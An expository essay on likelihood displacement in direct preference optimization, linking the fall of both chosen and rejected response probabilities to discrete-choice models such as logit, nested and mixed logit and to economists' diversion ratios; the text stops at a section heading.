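# Where probability goes when pairwise preference training makes both responses less likely

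## Pairwise preference training and the fall of both probabilities

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, people or another AI model mark the better response in each pair, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for this, dates from 2023. Within a year, several groups had noticed that DPO often made both responses less likely, even as it widened the gap between them. The lost probability must go to other responses, most of which nobody had compared with anything.

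### How a language model spreads probability over responses

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes from it one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the token scores. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

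$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

Every token gets some positive probability, and raising one token's score while the others stay put lowers the probability of all the others.

The probability of a whole response is a product of such terms. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

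where $x$ is the prompt, $y_k$ the $k$-th token of the response, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Seen this way the model is a policy: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

These probabilities sum to one, even though there are too many possible responses to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens alone. The probabilities of the possible first tokens sum to one. The probability of each first token is then split among the possible second tokens with nothing left over, and the same happens at every later token. One token means "stop", so as long as generation always stops eventually, the finished responses together have all the probability.

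Any particular long response therefore has a tiny probability, and researchers work with natural logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. Lowering the log probability by 1 divides the probability by about 2.72.

### From comparisons to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older procedure with three phases. Developers first train the language model on good example responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, to human comparisons of responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward.

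Fitting a reward to comparisons takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

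where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a chance of one half, and a lead of two units gives about 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

The reinforcement learning phase does not chase reward alone, because a policy that strays far from its starting point reaches texts on which the reward model has never had a human check. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

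$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

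This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, the reference probability times the exponential of the scaled reward, with a constant $Z(x)$ that makes it sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

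Substituting $\pi^*$ reduces the expression to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The formula already holds a small surprise. A response gains probability at the optimum exactly when its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is an average of the rewards of all responses, weighted towards the best of them. To gain, then, a chosen response has to beat that average, and beating its partner in the pair is not enough. If both members of a pair are mediocre, the ideal policy lowers both. A joint fall is not by itself proof that training has missed its objective. (The formula also fixes the odds between any two responses without regard to the rest, a property that students of human choice call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

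Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible response. The DPO derivation gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response of a training pair and $y^-$ for the rejected one. What remains of the difference is $\beta$ times the margin:

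$$m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

Fitting this by maximum likelihood, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum, means minimising the average over the training pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)$$

The loss requires no reward model and no sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it goes down when the chosen response's shift away from the reference exceeds the rejected response's shift. Both shifts can be negative, in which case both responses are less likely than they were under the reference.

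The cancellation removes $Z(x)$, the only quantity in the derivation that involved all the other responses. In the older procedure, the optimiser keeps drawing fresh responses from the policy and the reward model scores them, so a bad response that became more likely would appear among the samples and lower the average reward. DPO trains only on a fixed list of pairs. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls losses of this family under-specified for that reason.

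The gradient of the loss looks more reassuring than the loss does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,\big(g^+ - g^-\big)$$

Here $g^+$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest, and $g^-$ is the same for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the bracket as one push that raises the chosen response's probability and another that lowers the rejected response's, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. This describes each push accurately on its own, but both act on the same parameters. If the two probabilities depend on those parameters in similar ways, lowering the rejected response's probability also pushes the chosen response's down, and the combined update can make the chosen response less likely than before.

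### Likelihood displacement

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.10 each. After training, the chosen response has a probability of 0.04 and the rejected response 0.01. Their combined probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, so the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.80 to 0.95. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) states the general rule that whenever the changes in the two responses' probabilities sum to less than zero, probability shifts to responses outside the training data.

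This training went well by DPO's measure. The chosen response fell to four tenths of its old probability and the rejected response to one tenth, so the margin rose from zero to $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss dropped from 0.693 to 0.626. A policy that raised the chosen response to 0.16 and lowered the rejected one to 0.04 would have the same margin and loss, without changing the total probability of all other responses.

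In the first outcome, if the other responses all rose in the same proportion, the formula for the optimum shows that the trained policy is exactly optimal for a reward function that scores each of them about $1.09\beta$ above the chosen response. The labellers made no such judgement, only that the chosen response was better than the rejected one.

Razin and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name, likelihood displacement, and a formal definition. Take a model before training, with parameters $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and after it, with parameters $\theta_{\text{fin}}$, and suppose that training did reduce the preference loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Likelihood displacement occurred if the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell:

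$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

A single pair meets the definition if its chosen response has a lower log-probability after training than before. The result for individual pairs can differ from the result for the average, since a few steep falls in log-probability can outweigh many small rises. The definition does not include the rejected response, but a lower loss ordinarily means a wider margin between the two responses, so when the chosen response's log-probability falls, the rejected one's has usually fallen further.

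The definition also covers both harmless and harmful displacement. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the probability of "Yes". The same log-probability curves can occur in either case.

Measured falls are often far larger than the one in the worked example. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open research model, on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human comparisons between assistant replies. The chosen responses lost 11.90 log units on average, which divides a probability by almost 150,000. The margin still grew by 14.45 because the rejected responses lost 26.35. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) recorded an extreme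 case in GPT-2 Medium. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the mean log-probability of chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of rejected responses from −258.9 to −436.9.

A log-probability of −247 is a probability of about $10^{-107}$, so even if such a response lost all of its probability, the total probability of the other responses would barely change. The change that matters is in the token probabilities. Wherever the next token of the chosen text loses probability, the other tokens at that position together gain exactly as much, and the model departs from the chosen text more often at that point. If those responses were 200 tokens long, a fall of 61 log units would mean that each token kept on average about 74% of its earlier probability. Over a whole text, this adds up to many more departures, which may lead to a rewording or to something else altogether.

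### The first reports and the first suspects

Pal and colleagues described the fall in the chosen response's probability in *Smaug*, a February 2024 paper. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal's group suspected that the cause was pairs with a low edit distance, where a few changes turn one text into the other. Three more papers followed in April.

For *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell as training went on, and it fell more when the model had first gone through supervised training on those same solutions. The pairs differed in correctness, which is clear-cut, and the model wrote most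 of the texts itself, so poor labels or text from other sources are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The role of that supervised phase is the subject of an argument in *From r to Q* (2024), by Rafailov and other co-authors. It starts from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big) \le 0$$

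On average, responses drawn from the reference model must lose log-probability whenever the policy changes at all. If a model gives two responses 0.5 each and training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, the average change in log-probability is −0.22, even though the two responses still hold all the probability. Developers commonly make the reference model by supervised training on the chosen responses. To the extent that the model then reproduces those responses, they behave like its own samples, so their average log-probability must fall too. The results of an experiment with Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts were consistent with this. With the supervised phase, the log-ratios of both chosen and rejected responses declined. Without it, they showed little trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

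The identity is exact, and it gives a useful reason not to treat every fall in probability as damage. But it is limited as an explanation. Tajwar and colleagues object in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that the identity forces the probability of the chosen responses down only when the reference model matches their distribution exactly. They add that ordinary training does not achieve this match, and that the probability often falls anyway.

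Tajwar and colleagues suspected that the model's capacity, the amount of data and the similarity of the two responses affect whether both probabilities fall. In a toy problem with ten-token responses, a close relative of DPO made the chosen responses more likely when there were few prompts. As the number of prompts grew, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together. Among full language models, Pythia-1.4B, trained on the AlpacaFarm comparisons, lost probability on both responses, while Mistral-7B, trained on the UltraFeedback comparisons, gained on the chosen responses and lost on the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues attributed the difference to the larger model's capacity and to UltraFeedback's pairs, which often set a stronger model's answer against a weaker one's. That may be right, but the two runs differ in model, data and starting point, so they cannot show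 which of these caused the difference.

UltraFeedback also contains near-duplicates. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) quote one pair in which both responses read "Female." and another in which the two differ by little more than the phrase "the protagonist". No policy can widen the margin between identical responses, and it has few tokens with which to widen the margin between nearly identical ones. They also found the average fall on test data, so it is not confined to the training pairs.

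None of these suspected causes is necessary. Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one prompt and one-token responses, and also in models that had skipped the supervised phase. Large datasets, long responses and supervised training can still make the fall worse. Papers have continued to report the problem. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) cite eleven papers on the joint fall in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still lists it as a critical issue.

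The early explanations all account for why the chosen response becomes less likely. Tajwar and colleagues could say only that the freed probability goes to other responses, which might be good or bad. Researchers have offered different explanations for which responses gain. Some point to the loss, which has no term for these other responses. Others point to the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose, the way a gradient step passes through the softmax, or how similar the model's internal vectors are for different texts.

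## How discrete-choice models predict substitution

Firms and competition authorities want to know which products buyers switch to when one becomes more expensive or is withdrawn. Economists have long studied this question, which is much like asking where displaced probability goes. Their discrete-choice models describe people who each pick one option from a list, and use assumptions about how people choose to predict which options gain. These models also give a baseline for language models. If an unseen response becomes more likely after preference training, the rise is surprising only if it differs from what we would have expected anyway.

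### Random utility and the logit model

Most of these models start from random utility. A person values option $j$ at

$$u_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j$$

and picks the option with the highest total. $V_j$ is the systematic part, which a researcher can tie to features such as price or speed. The noise term $\varepsilon_j$ stands for everything the researcher cannot see, such as habit, mood or an unrecorded feature. The person may know exactly what they want, but the researcher can predict only probabilities.

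Those probabilities depend on the distribution of the noise. Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis note in *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data Alone* (2023) that the most common assumption is that each option's noise is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, for which $\Pr(\varepsilon < z) = \exp(-e^{-z})$. This distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and it is convenient because the probabilities then have a closed form.

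Suppose that option $j$ has a total utility of exactly $t$. A rival $k$ falls short of $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t-V_k)})$, and because the draws are independent, the chance that all rivals fall short is the product of these terms. Multiplying by the density of $j$'s own utility at $t$ and adding up over all values of $t$ gives

$$P_j = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{V_j}e^{-t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_k e^{V_k}\Big)\,dt = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

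The substitution $z = e^{-t}$ turns the integral into that of a simple exponential. The result is the logit model, which has the same form as the softmax, with utilities in place of token scores. For two options, it reduces to the sigmoid of the difference in utility, so the Bradley-Terry model is the logit model for pairs.

The choice probabilities also depend on the amount of noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, an online textbook chapter, gives the variance of the Gumbel distribution as $\pi^2/6\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is a scale parameter and $\pi$ is the usual mathematical constant. In the logit formula, $\mu$ multiplies every utility. When $\mu$ is small, the noise is large and the choice probabilities are nearly equal, whatever the systematic utilities are. When $\mu$ is large, the option with the highest systematic utility is almost always chosen.

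### Proportional substitution

Dividing one logit probability by another cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{P_i}{P_j} = e^{V_i - V_j}$$

No third option appears on the right side, so the odds between $i$ and $j$ stay the same however many other options are on the list. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

In the standard counterexample, a commuter can drive to work or take a blue bus. In the version that Bierlaire teaches in *Nested logit*, both journeys take equally long and only travel time matters, so each option has a probability of 50%. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options have the same utility, so the logit model gives each a probability of one third, and the share of driving falls from 50% to 33%. We would expect driving to stay at 50% and each bus to have 25%. Steenburgh, in *The Invariant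 Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models* (2008), traces the bus example to a 1974 paper by Daniel McFadden, the economist who did most to develop the logit model, and lists older versions of the objection that use Beethoven and Debussy, and a pony and a bicycle.

The error comes from treating the noise as independent. Whatever makes a commuter dislike the red bus on a given morning, such as crowding, makes them dislike the blue one too. The logit model draws the noise for each bus separately, which gives the buses two chances to be preferred to the car.

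Displaced probability corresponds to removing an option. Suppose the car, the red bus and the blue bus each have a one-third share, and the red bus is taken out of service. The odds between the car and the blue bus must stay even, so each rises to one half, and half of the red bus's riders start driving.

A single number summarises such forecasts. The diversion ratio, which Conlon and Mortimer examine in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (2021), is the fraction of the people leaving one product who switch to a particular other one. It extends naturally to several products at once. Let $s_k$ be the share of option $k$ (a probability here, not a token score), and let options A and B lose appeal while the utility of everything else stays put. Under IIA the remaining options keep their odds against one another, so they all grow by the same factor. Together they started with $1 - s_A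 - s_B$. The part of the combined loss that goes to $k$ is therefore

$$D_k = \frac{s_k}{1 - s_A - s_B}$$

Each other option gains in proportion to what it already had, so this pattern is called proportional substitution. The other options gain in the same ratio whether A and B become slightly less appealing or are removed completely. Conlon and Mortimer prove this for a single weakened product and find that, among the usual models of demand, only the plain logit and a linear model have this property.

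In any model, $s_k/(1-s_j)$ is the share of $k$ among people who do not buy $j$. Using it to predict what buyers of $j$ would switch to assumes that they have the same tastes as everyone else, but bus riders, for example, tend to like buses more than other people do.

### Nested and mixed logit

One remedy is to let similar options share some of their luck. The nested logit model sorts the options into groups, called nests, and lets the noise terms within a nest be correlated. If $g$ is the nest that contains option $j$, then

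$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j/\lambda}\Big(\sum_{i\in g} e^{V_i/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda-1}}{\sum_h \Big(\sum_{i\in h} e^{V_i/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}}$$

where $h$ runs over all the nests. The similarity parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means that the options in a nest are closer substitutes. (Each nest may have its own $\lambda$. One value is enough here.) At $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the plain logit again.

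The nested logit model can be split into two steps. Within each nest, an ordinary logit with utilities $V/\lambda$ divides the probability among the options. Probability is divided among the nests in proportion to their weights, where a nest's weight is the sum of $e^{V/\lambda}$ over its options, raised to the power $\lambda$. Adding a copy with the same utility to a one-option nest doubles the sum but multiplies the weight by only $2^\lambda$. If both buses are in one nest, the car is alone in another, and all three have equal utility, the buses together have a share of $2^\lambda/(1+2^\lambda)$. This is 67% at $\lambda = 1$, 59% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and close to 50% as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

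IIA still holds within each nest. The modeler also has to choose the nests in advance, and choosing them badly leads to bad forecasts.

The mixed logit model goes at the problem from the side of the people. Each person chooses by a plain logit, but tastes differ, and the model averages over them:

$$P_j = \int \frac{e^{V_j(\tau)}}{\sum_k e^{V_k(\tau)}}\,dG(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ stands for a person's tastes and $G$ for their distribution in the population. With a finite number of types, the integral becomes a weighted sum. Suppose that type $i$ makes up a fraction $w_i$ of the population and chooses option $j$ with probability $s_{ij}$. When option $j$ disappears, Conlon and colleagues give the fraction of its share that moves to $k$ as

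$$D_{j\to k} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{s_{ij}}{s_j}\cdot\frac{s_{ik}}{1 - s_{ij}}$$

The last factor is proportional substitution within one type. The factor before it, together with $w_i$, gives the mix of types among people who lost their option, where types that liked $j$ are over-represented. The population therefore violates IIA even though every individual obeys it. For example, if some people love buses and others love cars, nearly all the riders of a cancelled red bus are bus lovers, who switch to the blue bus.

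### One example, three forecasts

In an invented example, a request has four possible answers. A, B and C are refusals, with shares of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. D complies and has a share of 0.30. If A and B are removed, their combined share of 0.60 has to go to C and D.

Under the plain logit, C and D keep their odds of one to three. C ends with $0.10/0.40 = 0.25$ and D with 0.75.

In the nested logit, the three refusals share one nest with $\lambda = 0.5$, and D has its own. The refusals' shares are in the ratio 4:2:1, so removing A and B cuts their nest's inner sum to one seventh of its value. The nest's weight falls by a factor of only $7^{0.5}$, or about 2.65, from 0.70 to 0.265, while D's weight stays at 0.30. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives C about 0.47 and D about 0.53.

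For the mixed logit, suppose that 70% of people choose only refusals, so they never take D, and the other 30% choose only compliance. Everyone who had picked A or B is in the first group and moves to C, so C's share rises to 0.70 and D's stays at 0.30.

| Model | C after removal | D after removal | Part of the loss that goes to C | Part of the loss that goes to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 75% |
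| Nested logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.47 | 0.53 | 61% | 39% |
| Mixed logit, two pure types | 0.70 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |

All three models fit the starting shares exactly, so data on how often people pick A, B, C and D from the full list cannot tell them apart. But their predictions for the fraction of the loss that goes to compliance range from zero to three quarters. Only data on how the shares change when an option weakens can show which model is right.

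The mixed logit's result depends heavily on how pure the types are. If refusal-lovers pick D 5% of the time, compliance-lovers pick it 95% of the time, and 72% of people are refusal-lovers, which keeps the starting shares unchanged, then C ends with 0.53 instead of 0.70. With A and B gone, refusal-lovers have to choose between C, which was never a favourite, and D, and more than a quarter of them choose D.

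In the nested logit, diversion also depends on the size of the change. If A and B become slightly less appealing by equal amounts, C gains about 45% of the share they lose, compared with 61% if both are removed entirely. A diversion ratio measured on a small change may therefore poorly predict the effect of a large one.

### How far the richer models reach

McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000) that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Their proof replaces the true utility function with a polynomial in the features of the options and the person, adds a small amount of Gumbel noise, and treats the polynomial's random coefficients as the varying tastes. They acknowledge that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which distribution of tastes to use or how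 many terms the polynomial needs.

In practice, researchers often describe each product by a handful of features and let utility be linear in them. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows when such a model is flexible enough for choices from a fixed list of options and from every shorter list drawn from it. The condition is that the feature vectors are affinely independent, meaning that no option's features are a weighted combination of the others' with weights that sum to one. This generally requires the number of features to be at least the number of options minus one.

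To see why, suppose a short, a medium and a long response have evenly spaced lengths, and length is the only feature. People differ in their taste for length, and each response also has a fixed bonus that is the same for everyone. Nobody ranks the medium response last if its bonus exceeds the average of the other two bonuses, and nobody ranks it first if its bonus is below that average. The model therefore cannot represent a population in which some people love the medium response and others hate it, except through random noise. Adding the square of length as a second feature fixes this. The polynomials of McFadden and Train include squares and higher powers, so the two results agree.

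The 2026 paper applies its test to sales data for four DVDs with two features each, one fewer than linear mixed logits need to approximate all 24 possible rankings. These models cannot closely approximate half of the rankings, and they cannot produce substantial substitution between products 1 and 3 or between products 2 and 4. A shop that relied on such a model could drop the wrong title and lose customers it expected to buy another.

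The condition cannot realistically hold for texts, because a reward model typically scores a response as a linear function of a few thousand internal features, and there are far more possible responses than features. Averaging over many such reward models to represent different judges is more flexible than using one, but if the models share the same features, the average cannot reproduce every possible population of judges.

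Nested logit has a further restriction, which Steenburgh discovered and named the invariant proportion of substitution. When a product improves, the share of its new buyers who come from a given competitor is the same whichever attribute improved. Suppose laptop A is light and slow, C is heavy and fast, and B is halfway between them in weight and speed. The maker of B can cut its weight or raise its speed, and either improvement wins 20 extra buyers. A lighter B is more like A, so one would expect most of the 20, perhaps 14, to come from A. A faster B is more like C and might take only 6 from A. Under nested logit, if 14 come from A after the weight cut, 14 must also come from A after the speed increase.

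The proof is one application of the chain rule. In these models, the features of B affect the choice probabilities only through the number $V_B$. A change in weight and a change in speed may change $V_B$ by different amounts, but the probabilities then depend only on its new value. Steenburgh shows that the same holds for every model in the family that includes nested logit, and for probit models with correlated normal noise.

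For the four answers, this means that the reason refusal A loses appeal doesn't affect where its probability goes. With the nests and the $\lambda$ used above, a small loss of probability from A goes 47% to B, 24% to C and 29% to D whether A is rewritten to be ruder or longer, even if B is polite and long while C is rude and short.

Including different types of buyers reduces this problem in the aggregate. Steenburgh imagines salespeople, who care more about weight, and scientists, who care more about speed. Within each group, new buyers come from A and C in fixed proportions, whichever attribute improves. But the weight cut attracts mostly salespeople and the speed increase mostly scientists, so overall A supplies 57% of the new buyers after the weight cut and 43% after the speed increase. Each person still behaves in the way that seemed implausible.

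### Measuring diversion

Economists can't infer substitution from shares alone, so they look at what people choose when an option becomes less attractive or unavailable. Conlon and Mortimer treat this as an experiment in which the treatment is "not buying product $j$" and the outcome is what the person buys instead. A small price rise applies the treatment only to buyers who were close to leaving, while removing the product applies it to all of them. Asking buyers for their second choice also covers all of them, as when the UK's competition authority asks shoppers where they would go if their store closed.

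The methods give different averages because they cause different buyers to switch. In the model that Conlon and Mortimer fitted to American car sales, about 3.2% of the buyers who leave the Honda Accord after a small price rise move to the Toyota Camry. If the Accord is removed from the market, the figure is about 3.8%, because its most loyal buyers must then switch too, and they tend to like the Camry as well.

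Plain logit does far worse on the same data, which cover 21 years and up to 150 car models a year. Conlon and Mortimer computed the diversion from each car to its closest substitute, and the median was 4.63% in a mixed logit with simulated second choices and 0.46% in plain logit. Most households buy no new car in a given year, so plain logit, which assigns departing buyers in proportion to market share, predicts that about 89% of them would buy none. The mixed logit predicts about 14%. Plain logit usually identified the right closest substitute but got the amount of diversion wrong. The second choices were simulated from a fitted model, so this comparison is between two models, but survey data point the same way. Conlon and colleagues used a 2015 survey in which 53,328 car buyers listed other cars they had considered, and their model matches a diversion of about 67% between two cargo vans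 while keeping diversion between similar saloon cars below 10%.

Actual removals are rarer. In an earlier version of *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, Conlon and Mortimer (2019) removed popular snacks from a set of vending machines and tracked sales of the remaining products. Demand also varies for other reasons, so they compared the machines with suitable control observations. The raw estimates were noisy, but they became much more precise when the diversion ratios from a removed snack, including the one to buying nothing, had to sum to one.

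### Carrying the tools over to a language model

Formulas of the logit type turn up in three places in preference training, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The Bradley-Terry model describes how a judge chooses between the two responses in each training pair. It assumes that the judge's choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and this assumption may be false. If it is, the rewards that developers infer from the comparisons will be inaccurate. But the assumption does not directly affect how the policy's probabilities change during training.

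Any distribution without zeros is the softmax of its own log-probabilities, so no behaviour could refute the policy's softmax. If one token's score falls and all the other scores at that position stay the same, the other tokens gain probability in proportion to what they already had. The formula doesn't determine whether the other scores stay the same.

A parameter update generally also changes the scores, or utilities in choice-model terms, of responses outside the training pair, since all the scores depend on the same parameters. Neither Bradley-Terry nor the softmax implies proportional substitution after training, so observing it would be a finding about the update.

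Even without training, where the probability goes depends on whether one removes whole responses or blocks single tokens. Suppose that, of the four answers, A and B both begin with "I cannot", C begins with "I will not" and D begins with "Sure". Redrawing the whole response whenever A or B comes up gives C a probability of 0.25 and D 0.75, as under plain logit. If one instead blocks the token "cannot" after "I", the first token is still "I" with probability 0.70, and every response that starts that way now continues as C. C then has 0.70 and D has 0.30, as the mixed logit with pure types predicts. Responses that share an opening behave like a very tight nest as long as only the scores after that opening change. An actual training step differs from both operations because it changes scores at every position of both responses, and elsewhere too.

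There is one idealised case in which proportional substitution among unseen responses does follow. The exact optimum of reward minus the KL penalty is a logit model in which the utility of a response $y$ is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + r(x,y)/\beta$. For two unseen responses $u$ and $v$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(u\mid x)}{\pi^*(v\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,u)-r(x,v))/\beta}$$

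If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as in the reference model. If all unseen responses have the same reward, their probabilities all change by the same factor. When a training pair loses probability, each unseen response $k$ then gains the fraction $\pi_{\text{ref}}(k\mid x)/(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x))$ of the loss, which is the logit diversion ratio. In the earlier example, the pair's members fell from 0.10 each to 0.04 and 0.01. An unseen response that started at 0.08 held a tenth of the probability outside the pair, so it would gain a tenth of the 0.15 that the pair lost and rise to 0.095.

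This baseline can be undesirable. Suppose that the four answers are a reference model's responses to a harmful request, that a labeller preferred refusal A to refusal B, and that C and D have equal rewards because no comparison ever separated them. If the ideal policy lowers the probability of both A and B, three quarters of what they lose goes to D, which complies with the request. This happens even when the optimisation works correctly, because the reference model gave D three times as much probability as C.

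If C and D ended at 0.47 and 0.53 instead, the odds of C to D would have risen by a factor of 2.65. An ideal policy would raise the odds that much only if C's reward exceeded D's by about $0.97\beta$.

### Measuring diversion by sampling

A diversion ratio for one exact text is of little use, because any single long response has almost no probability to lose. The workable unit is a group of responses with the same meaning or function. For a given prompt, one would draw many responses from the reference model and many from the trained policy, using the unmodified probabilities in both cases, since the usual shortcuts that cut off unlikely tokens would distort the shares. People or a classifier would then sort the responses into groups without knowing which model produced them. If $p_k$ is the share of group $k$ before training and $q_k$ its share afterwards, and $L$ is the set of groups that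 contain the training pair and have lost probability, the diversion ratio of any other group is

$$\hat D_k = \frac{q_k - p_k}{\sum_{j\in L}(p_j - q_j)}$$

The proportional-substitution forecast to compare it with is $p_k/(1-\sum_{j\in L}p_j)$. This forecast also applies to groups of unseen responses, because if every unseen response grows by the same factor, so does every group of them.

The choice of groups still matters, much as the choice of nests does. Treating "refusal" as a single group hides a shift from curt refusals to helpful ones, but very fine groups leave too few samples in each. Sampling error can hide changes even in broad groups. Suppose the pair's groups lose five percentage points and a group that began at 10% gains a quarter of that, or 1.25 points. With 1,000 samples from each model, the standard error of the measured change is about 1.4 points, larger than the change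 itself. A hundred times as many samples would reduce it to 0.14 points.

For any given opening of a response, the model outputs the probability of every possible next token, so one can compute the diversion to each token exactly, without sampling, from the probabilities before and after training. However, tokens don't correspond one-to-one with meanings. "No" and "Never" may begin the same refusal, and "I" may begin almost anything.

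The vending-machine experiment suggests a control. Training covers many prompts at once, so pairs for other prompts can also shift the probabilities of responses to the prompt under study. Training a second copy of the model on everything except that prompt's pairs would show how much of the change comes from the other pairs. The comparison should also use losses of probability of similar size, because outside the plain logit the ratio can change with the size of the loss.

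Economists often constrain estimated diversion ratios to lie between zero and one, because in a random utility model no option can lose share when its rivals become less attractive. That restriction would be a mistake for a language model, where an unseen group can lose probability along with the training pair and so have a negative diversion ratio. If the control run rules out the other prompts as the cause and the ratio is too far below zero to be sampling error, the update must have lowered that group's scores as well.

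## The view that the training loss leaves the destination open

The simplest explanation of likelihood displacement is that the DPO loss doesn't rule it out. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. For a given margin, it is the same whether their combined probability grows, shrinks or almost vanishes, and no matter which other responses gain or lose probability as a result.

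### One equation for two probabilities

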